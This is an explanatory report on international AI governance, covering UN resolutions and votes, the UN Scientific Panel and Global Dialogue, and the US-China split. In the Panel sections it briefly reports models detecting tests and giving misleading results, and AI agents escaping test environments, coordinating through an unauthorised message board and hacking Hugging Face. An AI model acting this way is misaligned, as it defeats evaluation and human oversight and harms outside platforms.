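# Multilateral and national approaches to governing AI: development aims, non-military scope and competition between major powers

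## Who makes rules for AI: levels, forums and legal force

AI governance consists of the laws, international agreements and institutions through which governments shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments make these rules in two main ways. They meet in United Nations forums open to every state, which deal with ethics and development and mostly leave military uses to separate talks. Alone or in blocs such as the European Union, they also write laws that companies and public bodies must obey.

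Diplomatic interest in AI has risen fast. In the UN General Assembly's annual debate of September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, compared with five in the debate four years earlier, according to the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, as reported in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Written rules have also multiplied. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a UN advisory body that in 2024 found "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" but no comprehensive global framework.

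### Levels of rule-making

Multilateral rule-making is open to all or most states under common rules of participation. For AI, it happens mainly at the United Nations and its agencies. The earliest universal text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2021 by the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture.

Plurilateral rules come from a limited group of states. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, under the Hiroshima Process. Bilateral agreements are between two parties. In Lima in November 2024, for example, US President Joe Biden and China's Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

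Bloc-level regulation is binding law that shared institutions make for a group of states. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which Natorski describes as the first international legally binding regulation of AI. A single government can make national rules on its own, as China did in 2023 when it issued interim measures on public generative-AI services.

Scholars often use "multilateral" more loosely. Natorski follows the political scientist John Ruggie, who defines it as coordination among three or more states under general principles of conduct. The G7 is also multilateral by that definition. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing the UN with smaller clubs, because they differ in who may take part.

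Smaller groups can also grow. By 2024 the AI Recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, had 47 adherents, including nine from outside the organisation. A US-led Political Declaration on the military use of AI grew from 47 endorsing states in 2023 to 58 by the end of 2024. Both groups are still far smaller than the UN, which has 193 members, and those who join late accept wording that others have already agreed.

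### Binding and non-binding texts

A binding text creates legal duties, while a non-binding one states recommendations or commitments without legal force. Plurilateral texts can be either. The G7 code is voluntary, but the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drafted a convention on AI that binds any state that ratifies it.

Governments can spend years deciding whether rules should be legally binding. For more than a decade they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under a 1981 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The expert group there has a mandate to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*), which means the states had not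 agreed whether the result should be law. They still had not agreed in November 2026, when the talks ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia left the question of legal force open, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

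Most UN texts on AI are resolutions of the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. These resolutions are recommendations. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, the UN's guide for students, traces this to Article 10 of the UN Charter, which lets the Assembly discuss almost anything and "make recommendations" about it. Only the Security Council can bind member states at large, and according to UNITAR, the UN's training institute, it can do so only through resolutions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which concerns threats to the peace.

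In December 2025, for example, the Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that integrate AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. Despite the word "demanded", no state took on a legal duty, including the 118 that voted in favour.

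Within the UN, the General Assembly has the power to create bodies, call meetings and assign work to the Secretariat. In resolution 80/58 of December 2025, it decided to hold a three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva and told the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, to support the meeting and write a factual summary. States met on 15-17 June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The Assembly used the same power in resolution 79/325 to create the Panel, the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the Dialogue, its annual forum on AI governance. It gave them little money, requiring the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources and mandates", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

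Advocates of the UN also say that Assembly resolutions influence what states do. Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) says the resolutions have "political and moral clout" because every state belongs to the Assembly. This influence is plausible but hard to measure.

### Consensus and recorded votes

The Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus when no member asks for a vote. Any one of its 193 members can force a recorded vote, in which each delegation's yes, no or abstention is listed publicly. A government with reservations about a text can still let it pass by consensus and explain its position for the record.

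In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on AI, by consensus. At the same meeting, the United States requested a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States could have forced a vote on the AI resolution too, but chose not to.

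The United Nations guide estimates that about 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. It supports the practice on the grounds that states are less likely to carry out a resolution they did not vote for. But it gives no figures on compliance, and wording that nobody objects to may require very little of states.

When the Assembly votes, most questions need a simple majority. Questions of peace and security, elections and the budget need two thirds of the members present and voting, according to a guide by CRIN, a children's-rights organisation. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a text can pass with the support of much less than half the membership.

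In late November 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026); Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. The 79 states in favour make up about two fifths of the UN's members. The British delegation said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.

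### The UN bodies that matter

The Assembly divides its agenda between the plenary, which is the full Assembly in session, and six Main Committees. Every member state sits on every committee. A committee usually debates and approves a draft, and the plenary adopts it some weeks later by a similar vote. For example, the first resolution on AI in the military domain passed in committee in November 2024 by 165 to 2 with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and in plenary that December by 159 to 2 with 5 abstentions. Some drafts go straight to the plenary, as resolution 79/325 did.

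The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, including autonomous weapons and military AI. It rarely reaches consensus, though large majorities are common. In 2025 it approved 63 texts, only 14 of them (22 per cent) without a vote. That year's text on military AI passed the plenary by 167 to 5. The United States voted against it after supporting its predecessor. Its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

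Economic and development questions go to the Second Committee, where delegates discuss AI largely in terms of the digital gap between rich and poor countries. Russia took its 2026 draft there. Delegates disagree about development too, and 12 of the 13 texts the committee approved at that meeting went to a recorded vote.

The Security Council has fifteen members, including five permanent members with a veto: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It alone could impose binding rules on AI, but so far it has mostly listened to briefings. Natorski lists four Council meetings on AI between July 2023 and April 2025, none of which involved a vote. In November 2026 a Microsoft executive told the Council that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. The United States and China can each use their veto to block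 any rule they don't want to be bound by.

### Who makes a rule, and what it covers

Who makes a rule for AI (all states, some states or one) is separate from what the rule covers (civilian uses, military uses or both), and every combination exists. The UN's best-known AI forums exclude military uses, but states also make rules for those uses together, including at the global level.

| Who makes the rule | Civilian uses | Military uses | Both |
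|---|---|---|---|
| All or most states | Resolution 79/325, on the Panel and the Dialogue (2025) | Resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain (2025) | Pact for the Future (2024) |
| Some states | EU AI Act (2024) | US-led Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |
| One state | China's measures on generative AI (2023) | US Defense Department directive on autonomy in weapons (updated 2023) | US export controls on advanced chips to China (2022) |

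The right-hand column includes the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement in which states promised to keep assessing the risks of military AI. They annexed to it a Global Digital Compact that deals with civilian AI. The Bletchley Declaration, which came out of a British summit on the most capable AI models, is in the column only because its signers drew no line between civilian and military systems. The American chip controls are there because they restrict sales of the same hardware to both civilian and military buyers.

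The EU AI Act is in the civilian column because it has a scope exclusion, a clause that leaves certain uses outside a text without forbidding them. Legal force varies more by row of the grid than by column. The UN texts in the top row impose no legal duties on states, but all three national examples bind the people and bodies they address.

### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

Votes appear in the order for, against, abstaining. The UN votes up to 2024 are from Natorski.

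- **November 2021:** UNESCO's member states adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.
- **February 2023:** A summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, the first in the REAIM series, issues a call for action.
- **July 2023:** The Security Council holds a briefing on AI at Britain's initiative.
- **October 2023:** The G7 publishes its Hiroshima code, and China announces a Global AI Governance Initiative.
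- **November 2023:** The United States, China and others endorse the Bletchley Declaration.
- **December 2023:** The General Assembly adopts a resolution on autonomous weapons, 152-4-11.
- **March 2024:** The Assembly adopts a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus.
- **July 2024:** The Assembly adopts a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity building by consensus.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
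- **September 2024:** The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature, and the Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future.
- **December 2024:** The Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI in the military domain, 159-2-5.
- **February 2025:** More than 60 countries endorse the statement of the Paris AI summit; the United States and Britain refuse.
- **August 2025:** The Assembly creates the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus.
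- **December 2025:** The Assembly adopts resolutions on military AI, 167-5-5, and on AI in nuclear command, 118-9-44.
- **June 2026:** States hold the first UN meeting on military AI, in Geneva.
- **July 2026:** Governments sign the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai.
- **October 2026:** The First Committee backs a third military-AI resolution with 171 votes in favour and adds a "structured dialogue", as Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports.
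- **November 2026:** The CCW talks end without a firm commitment to binding rules, and the Second Committee approves Russia's draft, 79-57-47.
- **December 2026:** The plenary adopts a Chinese text on peaceful uses in the context of international security, according to CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026).

This record raises the question of what states gain and lose when they make AI rules for everyone through the UN, compared with writing binding law for themselves. Another question is whether an agreement limited to non-military AI can restrain competition between rivals, especially the United States and China.

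## What the United Nations has set up, and the limits of universal consent

The UN has two standing bodies on AI, neither of which can make rules. The Panel is meant to give every government the same scientific evidence, and governments meet yearly at the Dialogue to discuss what to do about it. The General Assembly created both by consensus, but six months later the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members. By then it had rejected any UN governance of AI.

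### From an advisory report to resolution 79/325

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, he recalled "serious concerns" at the time that a few countries and companies held most of the power over AI. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report recommended a scientific panel similar to those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. It also proposed a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI.

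Governments took up both ideas the same month in the Global Digital Compact, the annex on digital technology to the Pact for the Future. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". In it, governments promised to create the two bodies but did not settle the terms on which the bodies would work. Negotiations on those terms, led by Spain and Costa Rica, took many months and ended with resolution 79/325.

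The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. In choosing them, he must weigh expertise, geography and gender, give "due consideration" to government nominees, and select at most two from any one country or institution. UN employees cannot serve.

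The Panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and it does no research of its own. It produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when it sees fit. The resolution does not entitle it to inspect AI systems or demand data from companies. This is a handicap because much of the evidence about the most capable models belongs to the firms that build them.

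The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part. The resolution lists seven topics, including safe systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting.

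The co-chairs of the second Dialogue have the harder task of holding consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Those understandings then go into a high-level review of the Compact, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

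### The Panel's first report

Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, as co-chairs. The panel first met in March 2026 and finished a report three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report was published on 1 July as the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

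The Panel serves all 193 UN member states, but the Assembly had voted no new money for its work. Its secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, for their contributions and wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without them.

The report's central idea is an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but the technology changes so quickly that the evidence may come too late. Part of the problem is that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive only the data that developers choose to share. The Panel also found that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and producing misleading results.

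The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. The Panel, citing the UN's trade and development agency, reported that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It listed more than 40 types of governance instrument already in use, from codes of ethics to binding laws, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

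Specialists already knew much of this, but the range of people who put their names to it was new. The members included two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli. They agreed that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks could lead to catastrophe. However, no member had to endorse every point, and none spoke for a government.

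The report contains no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), attributes this to the co-chairs' view that recommendations would politicise the Panel's role as a source of evidence. The report comes close to making them in places, such as a passage that calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for hosting talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. That conclusion suits the Panel, which is itself a UN body. The report leaves out military AI because the resolution confines both bodies to the non-military domain.

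The Panel's shorter briefs may be more useful than its yearly report. In September 2026 a brief described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The account appears in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at New York University. The brief came two months after the incident, which is quick for the UN and much closer to the pace of the technology than a yearly report can be.

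### The Geneva Dialogue, 6-7 July 2026

Accounts of the first Dialogue's size differ. The co-chairs recorded more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, more than 20 of the 193 invited nations did not attend, although Guterres said in his opening speech that 193 nations were stepping through the door together.

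Six months of consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The agenda covered both, with separate sessions on AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safe systems, and human rights and oversight.

*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He proposed a child safety pledge committing companies to test any system that children can reach and have independent overseers check it. He also promised to send the Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries. The United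 States took part at working level, and its speaker, an adviser in the White House science office, talked about adoption and economic growth.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
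- Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must count throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it.

The weakness of these points is that few delegations would object to any of them. They set no baseline for frontier models, forbid no use of AI, and don't settle who should pay for the investment they call essential. The third point also hides a disagreement. EJIL: Talk! reviewed the delegations' statements and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in that of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Japan's and Türkiye's statements did not mention human rights either, while the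 EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. Almost no government will speak against child safety, so its inclusion probably made the agreement look wider than it was.

The Dialogue's future is also undecided. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly has so far mandated only one more Dialogue, in New York on 3-4 May 2027.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

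In the UN General Debate of September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements raised AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, states were working on the subject at three levels: in coalitions of like-minded countries, in a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents, and in the UN's new universal forums.

Before the debate, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. He also said that voluntary pauses by companies that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

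On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres went further and urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's own call to action focused on investment in AI capacity in the global South.

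The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence, and that "we must use them to build effective cooperation", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He added that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI systems.

This is much more than resolution 79/325 provides for. The resolution does not cover oversight of companies or verification of risks, and at most it calls for governments to reach common understandings. A Secretary-General can propose a framework but cannot adopt one. Guterres's deadline is sensibly timed, a few months after the New York Dialogue and during the session in which the Assembly will review the Compact. But his term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the idea. Participants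 in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise had already called the path forward unclear, partly because of the change of leadership.

### How the consensus broke

The United States was uneasy about UN work on AI before the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. According to CSIS, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and listed countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a policy goal. The US decision a month later not to force a vote on the resolution therefore did not amount to support.

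The United States openly broke with the UN's approach in September 2025. The day before the Dialogue's launch in New York, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States did not attend the launch.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved Guterres's list of 40 Panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained because of the Panel's Russian member, not because it objected to the Panel itself, according to the Associated Press. According to the United Nations, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter".

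Few members voted against, although 72 cast no vote. The dispute was over the Panel's membership and left its mandate unchanged. The two American experts on the list, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, took their seats. The vote matters because the minority included the United States, which has three quarters of the computing power that the Panel later counted.

### The American case and the replies to it

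Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the US mission at the February vote, said that the Panel went well beyond the UN's proper role and that the UN should not "dictate" how AI is governed. But the UN cannot dictate it. The Panel may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue ends in a summary by its co-chairs, and Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so a government can ignore all three without breaking any law.

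That answers the word "dictate", but the argument is also about where these bodies might lead. When Kratsios returned to the Security Council in September 2026, he warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The worry has some basis, since the advisory body wanted the dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework, and Guterres now wants one within a year, with independent oversight. But the United States could refuse to be bound at every later stage, by declining to ratify a treaty or by using its veto in the Security Council.

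The UN bodies can shape expectations without American consent, and other governments may then write those expectations into their own laws and purchasing rules. This is probably the better explanation of why Washington opposes bodies that have no power over it. The Trump administration wants American technology to spread American standards abroad, according to CSIS, while China wants states to develop norms and standards through international consensus, which would dilute US influence. Washington prefers instead to work with "like-minded nations" and rely on self-regulation at home. In September 2026 President Donald Trump gathered leading AI executives to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

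Lovelace also objected to ceding authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she criticised the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel. The Group of 77 and China welcomed the same list, having asked throughout for a "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" selection (Group of 77, 2026). So far the Panel's work does not support the concern about influence. Its first report warned that AI surveillance lets governments watch whole populations and that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". A panel controlled by Beijing or Moscow would be unlikely to write that. The Dialogue supports the American argument more, because many delegations there left out human rights.

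Another objection is economic, that global rules would slow innovation and the spread of AI. Guterres replied in Geneva that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold their makers to account, and that incompatible national rules raise costs. Neither side has much evidence. The UN bodies cannot delay a product, so they can hardly have slowed adoption. But the industries Guterres cited earned trust under binding rules backed by inspectors, and the UN has not set up such a system for AI. Some American companies seem unworried. Microsoft and Meta both spoke at the Dialogue's launch, although Meta also urged other countries to follow the US Action Plan.

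American policy was different until recently. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and under Joe Biden the United States sponsored a UN resolution on AI. The present opposition reflects the views of one administration, and a later one could drop it.

### Does universality cost depth?

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on more than what every participant will accept. CSIS similarly called the text of resolution 79/325 a compromise.

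One way to test this is to compare what people asked for with what the texts contain.

| Request | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| A dialogue that works towards a multilateral governance framework (advisory body, 2024) | A platform to "discuss international cooperation" and share best practices, with common understandings due from the second Dialogue (resolution 79/325) |
| An expert-driven, merit-based Panel (many Western states) | Members with "outstanding expertise", whom the Assembly appoints after the Secretary-General has considered governments' nominations (resolution 79/325) |
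| Common baselines for frontier systems (Guterres, July 2026) | "Inclusive and interoperable approaches" (co-chairs' areas of convergence) |
| Bans on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring (civil society groups, 2026) | No ban on any use (co-chairs' areas of convergence) |

The last request came from the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, a joint paper by five civil society coalitions. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, the coalitions wanted the co-chairs to include such red lines in their summary, along with prohibitions on manipulative design and on AI that enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

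In every row, the text is weaker or at least vaguer than the request. It is much harder to establish which governments each change was meant to satisfy. On the Panel's membership, CSIS reports that many developing countries stressed sovereignty and the right of states to shape the Panel, while many Western states wanted independent experts, and the resolution gives something to each group. CSIS does not link the other compromises to particular governments. The United States had the clearest motive for leaving out the framework, but that does not show that its delegation asked for the change. The co-chairs wrote their summary themselves and recorded only what they thought delegations shared, so governments did not strike out the baselines or the bans in a negotiation.

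The need for universal consent may also be blamed too much for vague agreements, since a small group of allies can write them too when its members don't want obligations. At the G7's June 2026 summit in Évian, leaders adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the group's own Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues note.

The Panel is a partial exception to the rule. Governments appointed its members but had no right to approve its report line by line, so the report was much more pointed than anything in the co-chairs' summary. States did have to agree on the Panel's mandate, and they ruled out recommendations and military uses, but the scientists were fairly free within those limits.

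The UN has gained considerable legitimacy among countries that had little say before, but almost none in Washington. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the global South to influence the direction of AI governance. CSIS concluded that American rejection substantially reduces the Dialogue's relevance in the near term.

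Governments have not yet had to make all the compromises that consensus requires, because neither the Panel's report nor the co-chairs' summary needed their approval. The common understandings due from the second Dialogue will need it. If the co-chairs want the United States to agree, they will have to find wording that an administration opposed to global governance can accept. A large majority would probably support something stronger, but an agreement without the United States would not be universal, and it would lack the leading AI power, whose participation matters most for frontier models.

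## Ethics and development as the aims of AI governance

The common understandings due from the second Dialogue will have to state what AI governance is for. Official texts usually name several aims together: protecting people from harm, spreading access to the technology and preventing catastrophe. Governments readily accept all of them in a preamble but disagree when a decision serves one aim at the expense of another. In November 2026 a UN text on AI for development drew 57 votes against, although few governments oppose development.

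### Three aims that official texts blend

Most work on AI ethics and human rights aims to protect individuals from harm that AI does now. For example, a bank's scoring model may refuse loans to one ethnic group, or police may use face recognition to follow protesters. Governments that put this aim first write rules on discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge an automated decision. The main example among treaties is the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose negotiators made trade-offs to reach consensus, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a report from the Berlin think tank GPPi.

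Development-oriented governance aims to give poorer countries access to AI and the skills, data and computing power to use it. It addresses the harm of exclusion, as when a farmer gets no useful advice from a model that does not work in her language, or a university cannot train researchers because it cannot afford the computers.

Specialists usually use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. This concern is mostly about frontier models, which very few countries can build, so rules to address it would apply directly to a handful of companies.

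The ethical and development aims often support one another. Testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili, for example, protects patients and makes the product more useful in East Africa.

The ethical and development aims of AI governance conflict over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and change them. A health ministry with a small budget can run such a model on its own computers, adapt it to local languages and keep patients' records in the country. It pays no fee for each use, and no foreign company can cut off its access. But the developer cannot recall a published model or stop someone from removing its safeguards. If the model is capable enough to help with a weapon, a government worried about catastrophe will want it kept closed, and the ministry would lose its cheapest way to use the best technology.

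Two texts from autumn 2026 show the difference in emphasis. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway signed a declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier systems before deployment. They also suggested that AI might need an international watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. According to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), Britain, China and the United States did not sign. In October, China published its Xiong'an Vision, which calls for more open-source cooperation so that developing countries get fair access to frontier AI. A government could support both texts by testing a model before publishing it, and would have to choose between them only if the model failed the test.

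Access to AI can also conflict with human rights. A city that accepts a cheap package of cameras and face-recognition software gets modern technology quickly, but its police also gain a tool for mass surveillance. Strict data-protection laws would limit this surveillance but raise costs for local start-ups that need data to compete with foreign firms.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation puts human rights and dignity first. It sets out ten principles, including proportionality, fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, and applies them to eleven policy areas such as health, education, gender and labour. Its clearest limit is that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. It covers development throughout and in a separate policy area, but hardly mentions catastrophic risk, which is unsurprising because governments negotiated the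 text before ChatGPT was released.

The Recommendation is not binding, so UNESCO tries to put it into practice through readiness assessments. A government and UNESCO complete a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. They then publish a report on what is missing and what to do about it. More than 70 countries had started or finished an assessment by 2025.

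An assessment can be useful to a ministry that has never counted its data centres or checked whether its privacy law covers automated decisions. But it has no pass mark, and a government that scores badly loses nothing. It also comes with no money to fill the gaps it finds. The method therefore helps governments that already want to act and puts very little pressure on those that use AI for the surveillance the Recommendation rejects.

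The United States was not a member of UNESCO when member states adopted the text. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI in general, which the United States had drafted. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the Assembly promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that would also benefit sustainable development, and stressed human rights in their design and use. The resolution had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to the Morning Star.

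The strongest passage in the UN General Assembly's AI resolution is about human rights. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights, as quoted in GZERO Media's *The UN's AI resolution*. The Assembly did not specify which systems those are, so a government accused of using one can answer that its system complies.

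Resolution 78/311, which China drafted, followed on 1 July 2024. It is about capacity building and asks states to share knowledge, train people, do joint research and transfer technology on terms that both sides accept. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. That phrase reads like a complaint about the American chip export controls in force since 2022, though the resolution does not mention them. The United States nevertheless supported the resolution.

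| Text | Protecting people | Spreading access | Preventing catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Main aim, with limits on social scoring and mass surveillance | One of eleven policy areas | Almost absent |
| Resolution 78/265 (2024) | A call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | A promise to close digital divides | Testing and risk reduction before deployment, in general terms |
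| Resolution 78/311 (2024) | Secondary | Main aim, through training, research and technology transfer | Almost absent |

The 2024 resolutions sponsored by the United States and China overlap considerably. Both cover only non-military AI and they share vocabulary, so a delegation could support both without contradiction. The United States wanted other governments to accept safeguards that resembled its own, while China wanted them to keep markets and technology open. Each could accept the other's text because neither resolution obliged anyone to spend money, release a model or sell a chip.

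### The figures behind the development case

Advocates of development-oriented governance rely heavily on a 2024 finding by the UN's High-Level Advisory Body that 118 of the 193 UN members had taken part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The initiatives included the OECD and G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The seven members of the G7 had taken part in all of them. Mills conflates the two counts and reports that only seven states had participated, but another 68 had joined at least one initiative, though not all.

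The number is good evidence that a small group of rich countries wrote the early rules, but weaker evidence about representation today. The advisory body left out UN texts such as the UNESCO Recommendation, in which all these countries had a say, and it finished counting before the Dialogue existed. Participation is also a weak measure of influence, because a country may sign a declaration that others drafted without having any effect on its content.

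Computing power is even more concentrated than diplomacy. The United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of the supercomputer capacity that the Panel counted. All other countries, including Japan, India and the whole of Europe, share the remaining tenth, so most rich countries also have only a small share.

A country can have access to supercomputers even if it has few of its own. A company in Nairobi can rent processors in Virginia, and that may be enough for using AI, as opposed to training a frontier model. But renting exposes the company to foreign prices and a foreign government's decisions, and it doesn't relieve shortages of electricity, engineers or data in local languages. A count of supercomputers therefore probably makes poorer countries look further from using AI than they are, and closer to having any control over it.

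### What capacity building has delivered

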